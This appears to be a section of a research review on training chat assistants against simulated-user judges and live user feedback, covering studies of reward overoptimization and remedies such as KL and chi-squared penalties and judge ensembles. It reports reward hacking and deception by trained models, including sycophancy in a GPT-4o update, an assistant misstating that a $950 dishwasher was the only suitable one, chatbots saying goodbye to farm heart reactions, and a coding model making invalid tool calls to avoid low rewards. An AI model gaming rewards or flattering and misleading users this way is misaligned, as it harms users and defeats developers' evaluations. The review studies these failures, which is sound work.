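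An observation in Wu and Khatua's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* supports this. They trained user simulators, not assistants, to write the replies that people would post on Reddit, and rewarded similarity to a reference reply. The reward rose steadily when another language model had written the 10,000 reference replies but barely changed when real people had written them, although the algorithm, amount of data and computing power were the same.

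To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each kind of text was to Qwen3-8B, a model that had seen neither set. Replies by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own replies, though a different company had built GPT-4o-mini. Human replies were generally less predictable and varied much more, since real people mocked the post or took it as a cue to analyse Reddit. Wu and Khatua conclude that the reward rose because of staying within a region of language that all these models already share. Part of the difference may have arisen simply because a single human reply is a noisy target that any model would struggle to match. Either way, the synthetic curve alone would have made the training look successful.

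### What the participants said, and what the study leaves out

The participants' explanations suggest what each assistant had learned. People who liked the role-play-trained assistant praised its complete drafts and clean structure, and those who didn't found it stiff and full of bullet points. Participants often called the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator personal, natural and attentive to the conversation, but it lost when they wanted something short or in a strict format. One participant preferred the starting assistant because its replies were "straight to the point", which suits a short blog post. Others noticed that it forgot details from earlier turns.

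Both trained assistants drew complaints from people who wanted plainer or shorter replies. Both had trained with the same judges, which were instructed to give the top score only to replies with thorough information. The judges may therefore favor long, full replies. A more realistic simulated user would not remove that bias, so if Maria likes short answers, she would lose out whichever simulated user the developer chose.

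The study has other limits. The assistant was small, the participants wrote in English, and each simulator produced only one trained assistant of each size, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter assistants did come out in the same order on WildBench, however. The results might also have been different on tasks with a right answer. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was about 13 points in creative writing and 10 in editing, but not statistically significant in maths or coding. Above all, the study provides very little evidence about a judge that scores replies as Maria would.

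### CollabLLM: a role-played user with a better outcome

Suh and colleagues took their basic role-play prompt, their judges' rubric and the outline of their human study from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which had reported success. *CollabLLM* trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. For writing tasks, the simulated user was given a finished article and steered the assistant toward writing something similar.

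To compute the reward for a reply, the researchers simulated three continuations of the conversation, up to two turns ahead, and scored each one on how closely the resulting document matched the article, how little text the user had to read and write, and how engaging a judge model found the assistant. A clarifying question produces no document by itself, but it can still earn a high reward if the draft that follows is closer to what the user wanted.

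Then 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each wrote a document with the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained version. Each person had at least eight turns and gave ratings from 1 to 10. Documents written with the trained assistant averaged 8.50, and 56.9% of its users rated their document as very good (9 or above), compared with 39.3% for the original model. They also finished 10.4% faster than people using the original model.

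The headline figure, a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, matches the difference between those two percentages. The difference in average ratings is much smaller. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* article reports a lead over the best baseline of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction. With about 67 people per assistant, chance could easily produce a difference of that size if ratings varied by about 1.5 points from person to person. The average time saved, 129 seconds, is perhaps more persuasive.

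The gains had been larger in simulation. In simulated document editing, a judge model rated how interactive each assistant was on a scale up to 100. The prompted baseline scored 62, and the trained versions 68 to 92. Training may also have made the assistant ask too many questions. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from about 10%. One participant in the human study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

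### RLHS: satisfaction before and after the outcome

In the simulated marketplace in *RLHS*, satisfaction rose while shoppers' outcomes got worse. *RLHS* then ran the marketplace with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot that knew the products' features. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose to keep the product or return it.

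Half of the participants used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, for which a simulated customer compared two conversations and picked the more satisfactory one. The other half used an assistant trained on hindsight feedback, for which the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before choosing. The researchers trained both assistants from Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate scoring model.

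| What the researchers measured | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the buyer's product lacks the required feature and 0 if they buy nothing. If the product has the feature, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A buyer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 gets 0.77. People who consulted the assistant trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing.

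At the end of the chat, people rated the two assistants almost the same, so a developer who had stopped there, with ratings from 200 real people, would have found nothing wrong. Among users of the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between that first rating and true utility. Real-user satisfaction is only a proxy when the consequences come later. Maria might give a high rating to a reply about a greenhouse heater, then discover a week later that the heater has no thermostat.

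The simulated customer may have been a good judge of first impressions. In a separate check, 30 people compared two chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority's choice matched the simulated customer's every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would match all ten about once in twenty tries. If the agreement is as good as it looks, the problem was that the simulated customer was predicting first impressions.

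During hindsight training, the simulated customer learned only about the product it had bought, so an assistant could still hide better offers. In one conversation, the hindsight-trained assistant told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. The study with people shows that hindsight is a better training signal than immediate feedback, but it didn't test the untrained assistant that both started from, so we don't know how either compares with it.

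### Why the results differ

The three studies probably disagree in part because they measured different things. Suh and colleagues had each person choose between two replies on the spot, CollabLLM compared ratings from separate groups, and the marketplace study compared two trained assistants with each other.

A more interesting difference is the reward. In CollabLLM, the finished article helped set the score, and in the marketplace, the simulated customer learned whether the television really had 8K resolution. In both cases, something besides the judge's taste limited how much reward a pleasing but useless reply could earn. Suh and colleagues rewarded their assistants only on two judges' opinions of how helpful the conversation was. Wang and colleagues rewarded only the final document, yet training with a prompted simulator still made editing worse, so an outside standard isn't sufficient.

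CollabLLM's assistant may also have benefited from learning from a stronger model. Its training began with simulated conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies and the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones. Learning from a much larger model's best replies could make a small Llama model better for real people even if the simulated user were a poor imitation of them. Wu and colleagues' human study did not separate this effect from the effect of training against the simulated user.

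### When the simulated user also gives the score

Suh and colleagues used judges separate from the simulated user, whereas Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, which comes closer to a simulated user judge. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma models on WildChat so that, before each message, the simulated user writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply and rates it from 1 to 5. That rating can then serve as the training reward.

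WildChat users did not leave ratings, so the simulator learned from ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from each conversation. On 909 conversations with human ratings, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ones, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters the advantage was smaller, 0.38 against 0.34.

An assistant trained on these private ratings met 41.4% of the requirements on WildBench, up from 28.8% before training. A prompted simulator with an outside judge reached 39.8%, and the other combinations fell in between. The standard deviation between repeated samples ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the 1.6-point gap between the best and worst of these results is probably more than sampling noise, but some of the gaps between neighboring results may not be. The method's clearer advantage is that it cut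 the computation for training by more than half. The results also seem to weaken Suh and colleagues' case for fine-tuned simulators. With a separate judge in both cases, replacing the prompted simulator with an ordinary fine-tuned one added less than one point here. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, which also used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and real opening messages, the same change added about five. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and scored every turn, either of which might explain the difference. They did not test their assistants with people.

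None of these studies trained an assistant against a judge playing a particular person and then had that person evaluate it. The marketplace study comes closest, because its participants received the same kind of requirement as the simulated customers. But the participants were playing a role, and the requirement was a single product feature that anyone could check. To test this with Maria, researchers would train an assistant against a judge with her persona, save versions during training, and have her choose between them without knowing which was which.

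There is some reason to expect a weaker result than the 58.1% that Suh and colleagues got from their best simulator. Their judges only had to recognise a generally helpful conversation, while a judge playing Maria also has to predict her particular tastes. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on close calls, a large model given only a persona predicted correctly about 54% of the time.

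## What has been seen in deployed assistants

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have published accounts of training deployed assistants on signals from their users. None of these accounts describes a judge that plays one particular person. Usually the company trained a model on real people's reactions or choices and used its scores as the reward. Problems still arose, even though these models had learned from actual judgments of replies. A role-played judge has not, so those problems are a warning for simulated user judges too.

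### Predicted hearts as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts because they were associated with users continuing to use the chatbot. Users whose first-day heart rate was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up rate.

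They trained a small Llama model on a million replies to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They first tested it on ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, by comparing its average score for each version with the change in hearts that version had produced in live use. The correlation was 0.95, an excellent result for a fixed test.

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using repeated best-of-4 selection with a KL penalty. All three had a reward for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (0.3), each from its own reward model. A further reward for predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

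| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. This is causal Goodhart, because a good conversation leads to both a goodbye and a heart, but saying goodbye early doesn't make the conversation good. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

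The heart predictor predicted hearts accurately. Its scores rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 10% and 28%, and chance could explain the differences between the predicted and live increases. The harm appeared in the sign-offs and the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 16% for the aggressive version, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. They suspect that the sign-offs increase short-term reactions but reduce long-term use. They don't report whether users of the three versions came back, although retention was their reason for choosing hearts.

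Han and colleagues tried to limit the effect mostly by testing different weights. They judged the moderate version the best balance, with no visible reward hacking, but it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Its gain in hearts is also uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, and it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, even though one person can send many. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but left this for future work.

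### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the cause of the change is clear. OpenAI, however, changed several things at once in an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes this and other changes, including changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

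Before release, automatic evaluations were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' positive signals, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". On Sunday, two days after the release, it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

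In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, let more people test updates before release and offer users a choice of personalities. In its second post, OpenAI said that behavior problems could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and, in some cases, run an opt-in trial before release.

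OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the thumbs reward from the other changes. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the thumbs reward, but better evidence that real users in a short test can favor a version that the developer soon decides is bad for them.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If the grader that counted them was similar to the one used in training, some of that drop could come from overoptimizing the score. Fortune (2026) reported that some users protested when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, partly because they found its successor cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every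 day.

### What a heart or a thumbs-up measures

Hearts and thumbs come from users themselves rather than a simulated user judge, so training on them avoids part of the problem. But a model that predicts these reactions can be wrong about new kinds of reply, and the reactions themselves may be a poor measure of whether the assistant helped. Meta's model predicted hearts well, so its experiment mainly showed that hearts are a weak measure of helpfulness.

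A thumbs-up shows only that the user liked a reply at that moment. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on simulated feedback of this kind, and it learned to encourage harmful habits. In *RLHS*, shoppers gave a misleading assistant good ratings until they learned how their purchases had turned out. Asking real users solves the problem only if developers ask about what they want to know.

How much people use the assistant isn't a safe substitute. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) describes research by OpenAI and MIT that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it does make time spent a poor sign that users are well served.

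Video recommenders provide some evidence on both sources of error. In a live test in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training on a learned reward model raised watch time by 0.54%, and training directly on users' behavior raised it by 0.61%, so removing the reward model gained little. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained on occasional satisfaction questionnaires. Users reported more satisfaction and watched for longer. Choosing a video is much simpler than answering a user's questions, but the result suggests that a company can train on a better measure of satisfaction without losing engagement.

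### A learned judge against live engagement

The clearest published case of a judge's score rising without a gain in live use comes from another Meta product, AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The main reward model was trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Before each release, the team measured how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's. After launch, the team compared the versions for a week among randomly assigned users.

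Successful versions usually won 50–65% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations. Version 12 won 70.7%, but the number of users who engaged barely changed (+0.05%) and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised those figures by 4.5% and 18.2%. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions. Its win rate on internal testers' conversations had dropped to 43.7%, which could have served as a warning.

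Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too hard and decided to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at about 60%. Engagement rose again in the next three versions. But they based the threshold on one failure, and they don't report retraining version 12 with less optimization to check whether too much optimization had caused it.

Models that predicted whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up did not reveal the problem either, as their scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12. The team considers them unsuitable as a direct reward because users tend to give a thumbs-up to a final answer rather than the clarifying question before it, and often do so at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. The team now uses these scores only to help rank candidate replies for the training data.

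The reward model also went out of date quickly. A version trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch but 57.2% of those in the next month's batch. This fits Choi and colleagues' proof that a judge has to agree with users on the replies the assistant currently writes.

Some drift came from the assistant copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, not from the judge. When the researchers hid emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Fixing a quirk in the judge may therefore not stop the drift.

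### A reward for one personality that affected the others

The disclosed case most like a simulated user judge involved a reward that OpenAI used in training its models, meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest.

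In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task. This judge quirk affected a deployed product and spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training the words became more common by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's outputs then went into later training data, and GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern even though it never launched with the personality.

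OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. OpenAI gives no satisfaction figures, and some people enjoyed the goblins. The leak matters more for a judge with personas. If Maria's judge overrates garden references, the assistant may also start making them to users who have never owned a plant.

### Training on live users instead of simulated ones

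Cursor avoids simulated users because they "unavoidably" introduce modeling error, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor instead turns people's responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

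*UserArena* (2026) gives an idea of how large the modeling error can be by comparing simulated shoppers with a real A/B test of two ways of ranking products. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the live change in click-through rate, several reproduced less than 20%, and two GPT-6 models overstated the change. The test covered only one pair of rankings and involved no assistant training.

Live rewards also had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. The model learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the low reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward did not penalize code it hadn't written. Cursor found this problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it then changed the reward. Meta's heart reward,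 by contrast, led to fewer questions, and neither reward measured whether a question was useful.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The clarifying questions show how important that condition is.

Users also change what they ask, which complicates even a randomized test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better by leading people to send prompts it already handles well. Suppose Maria rates an assistant's chat 9 and its medical answers 5, and asks for each equally often, so her average rating is 7. If a new version is no better at either but is chattier, and 80% of her messages are now chat, her average rises to 8.2.

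Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because companies choose which results to publish. Meta gives its characters' engagement only as percentage changes, and it redacted the figures behind the 0.95 correlation. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about its kind of model often depends on data that only the developer has. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) suggests how much accuracy outsiders lose without such data. The company replaced old replies in real conversations with a new model's and estimated how often unwanted behaviors, such as lying about tools, would occur after release. Estimates from its own recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for estimates from the public WildChat data. These forecasts cover behaviors that a grader can recognize, not whether users would be satisfied.

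## Limiting optimization and combining judges: penalties, early stopping and ensembles

A developer who doubts a simulated user judge can optimize less against it, combine it with other judges, or have it produce more than a score. Most tests of these remedies used judges that score replies in general, without a persona, so we are partly inferring how well they would work for a judge that plays Maria. In the one exception, the judge reads a user profile and writes a critique of each reply.

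### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual way to limit optimization is a KL penalty. It lowers a reply's reward if training has made that reply more likely:

reward = judge score − c × log(probability now / probability at the start)

The developer chooses the coefficient c. Suppose training has raised the chance of a reply about Maria's garden from one in a thousand to one in ten. The natural logarithm of this 100-fold increase is 4.6, so with c = 0.1 the reply loses 0.46 points. The average subtraction over all the assistant's replies equals c times the KL divergence.

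Gao and colleagues trained assistants with several penalties and compared them at equal KL divergence. At the same divergence, a penalty raised the training judge's score but did not improve the gold score. Training with a penalty settled at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

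The earlier example curve for reinforcement learning peaks at a gain of 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Stopping at a divergence of 3 still gains 1.26 and stopping at 20 gains 1.12, but stopping at 40 gains only 0.49. The limit therefore doesn't have to be exact, but the developer needs a rough idea of where the peak is. Meta's chatbots trained on users' heart reactions said goodbye too often even with a KL penalty.

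A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is only a rough guide to where to set the limit. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately wrong labels and treated each model in turn as the truth for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of PPO, but models with similar accuracy could produce assistants of quite different quality. For PPO, the most informative test pairs contained replies that ranked near the top. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore test the judge on replies better than the assistant's usual ones.

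### Chi-squared in place of KL

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for penalizing chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead of KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence is the average, over the optimized assistant's replies, of each reply's current probability divided by its probability at the start, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a reply that has become 100 times as likely counts as 4.6 in KL divergence and 99 in chi-squared divergence. The difference is greatest for rare, bizarre replies. Kwa and colleagues' assistant, which gives one such reply in ten thousand, has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000.

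Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the user gains:

true gain ≥ (judge gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

r is the correlation between the judge's scores and true value over the starting assistant's replies. The gains in judge score and true value are each measured in their own standard deviations over the same replies. If the right-hand side is positive after training, the user is better off. The theorem suggests maximizing the judge's score minus σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. The penalty is therefore larger when the judge is less accurate.

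In Gans's three-reply example, r is 0.88 and σ is 0.070, so the coefficient is 0.034. The assistant that maximizes this objective gives reply 1 about 95% of the time and reply 3 about 5%. The true value is 0.87, slightly above the 0.86 from the best KL penalty. In the example with the rose and drug drafts, where the judge prefers the worse draft for both questions, the penalty outweighs any gain in score and the assistant doesn't change.

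The estimate of r has to come from real users' ratings, and a sample can miss the replies on which the judge and the user disagree. Reply 3 makes up 2% of drafts, so there is a 36% chance that 50 rated drafts include none. If the sample contains only replies 1 and 2, the judge and the user seem to agree perfectly, so the estimate of r is 1 and the penalty is zero. Training then produces an assistant that always gives reply 3.

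Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the judge and a larger one as the ground truth. They tried several coefficients and reported the best one for each penalty.

| Training | True reward (median of five runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 16.37 | |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
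| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented a large loss, but the gain over not training at all was small. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation between runs. The chi-squared results varied less, which would matter to a developer who can do only one run. The researchers chose the best coefficient using the true reward, which a developer does not have.

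Penalties on single replies may also be too weak for long conversations. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, small changes to each insulin dose added up to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the doses did not improve on the starting policy, but adding a penalty on changes in the resulting blood sugar levels did. They expect the same distinction to matter for assistants trained on long conversations, though they did not test this.

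### Choosing n and hedging the choice

In best-of-n selection, the number of drafts, n, sets the strength of optimization. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n grows, average true value either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n. The proof assumes that no two replies get the same score, but many language model judges give tied scores.

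To find the best n, Khalaf and colleagues replace each judge score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the assistant's drafts. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average true value of the selected reply is the integral of that density times the true value at u. Suppose Maria's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the judge's percentile up to 0.9 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at percentile 1. Her average rating is then (9 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹) / (n + 1). One draft gives 0.45, four give 0.62, and sixteen give 0.43, which is worse than no selection.

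A developer can also hedge by not always sending the top-scoring draft. Soft best-of-n picks each draft with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If four drafts score 9, 8, 8 and 7 and λ is 1, their chances are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and at λ = 0 the scores have no effect. Khalaf and colleagues also propose generating a random number of drafts for each message, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. This lets the developer adjust the strength of optimization smoothly, and its results closely match those of an ideal KL-penalized assistant.

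In one test, the researchers built a judge that scored only the top 5% of 60,000 replies wrongly. Hedged selection achieved 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences, sometimes with 25% of the labels wrong. When ordinary best-of-n overoptimized, choosing the right λ or n recovered the peak true reward.

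The method needs true scores for a sample of replies to find that setting. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language model judge or a stronger reward model could supply them. For Maria, that would mean calibrating one model's scores against another's, and both models may overrate her garden. The method would be much safer if the calibration scores came from her.

### Combining several judges

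If judges have different quirks, a reply that exploits one of them should score poorly with the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models in place of one. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random initialization and the order of the examples. The researchers compared three ways of combining their scores:

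- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus w times the variance of the scores, where w is a coefficient.

Suppose five judges score a plain reply to Maria and a reply that mentions her garden.

| | Plain reply | Garden reply |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 9, 10 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Worst case | 7.0 | 5.0 |
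| Uncertainty-weighted (w = 0.5) | 7.0 | 5.3 |

The mean picks the garden reply because two judges rate it very highly. The other two methods pick the plain one.

With best-of-n and up to 12,500 drafts, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with the average single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, optimizing against the ensemble mean still led to overoptimization, but using the two cautious methods did not. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (c = 0.01). Eliminating it with a penalty alone required one 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final score.

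Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preference labels from people. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar replies, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time. Ensembles that varied the pretraining worked best. On a summarization task, their choices beat the starting assistant's replies 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models.

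But training still exploited the errors that all members shared. With an ensemble trained for helpfulness, the share of the assistant's replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The cautious formulas can't detect this kind of error. If all five judges give the garden reply a 9, the lowest score is 9 and the variance is zero.

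Both 2023 studies used reward models that are very small by current standards. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarizes later work, including ensembles that need less compute and whose members share most of their parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this sharing would make the members' errors more similar.

### How much independent evidence a panel provides

Averaging several judges' scores removes only the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose each judge's error has variance 1 and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The sum of k errors has variance k + k(k − 1)ρ, and dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

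variance of the average error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.6, five judges leave 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, and no number of judges goes below 0.6.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If true value in Maria's case also has variance 1 and everything is normally distributed, the gain from best-of-n is proportional to the correlation between the panel's score and true value. Five judges with ρ = 0.6 increase the gain by 9% over one judge, and an unlimited number by 12%. Five independent judges would increase it by 29%.

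A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better reply in 400 pairs with trusted labels. On average they were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a second set of 300 pairs it was 0.60. The three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. (These are correlations between right-or-wrong errors, so the formula applies only roughly to scores from 0 to 10.)

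Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when the weighting methods had access to the correct answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges provided only about two independent votes by a similar measure.

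People's errors were less alike than the models'. Kohli's measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models agree with each other more than with people.

Optimization probably makes this worse than the fixed correlations suggest. Training against a panel gains little from a quirk that only one judge has, so it will mostly exploit shared quirks. The remaining error on the replies that training makes common may therefore be almost entirely shared.

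Mixing strong and weak judges can increase the independence among them. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier judges raised Hossain and colleagues' estimate of the number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, though the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. On the second dataset, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

### Several wordings of one persona

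A cheaper option is to run one model five times with different descriptions of Maria, such as "a nurse who gardens" and "a hospital worker who likes brief answers". All five judges would share the same parameters and lack the same information that the persona leaves out. If the wording accounts for a tenth of the error variance, the correlation ρ between the judges' errors is 0.9, and averaging the five versions leaves 92% of a single judge's error variance.

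None of these studies measured ρ for different wordings of one persona, so the 0.9 is only an illustration. Related evidence is mixed, but it also suggests that such judges would make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues gave each of five models two prompt formats, and changing the format did not make errors less alike. Two judges they trained from the same model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge. But judges from the same model family made more similar errors on only one of two datasets.

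*SLMJury* (2026) instructed judges to be lenient or strict when marking answers right or wrong. In a test with very short outputs, the instructions barely changed the accuracy of two stronger judges, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, but the lenient instruction lowered the accuracy of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 10.2 percentage points. When judges could reason at length, the strict instruction lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points. Rewording a persona may therefore add nothing to a strong judge and cause a weak one to make new mistakes. These personas described a grading style, not a particular user.

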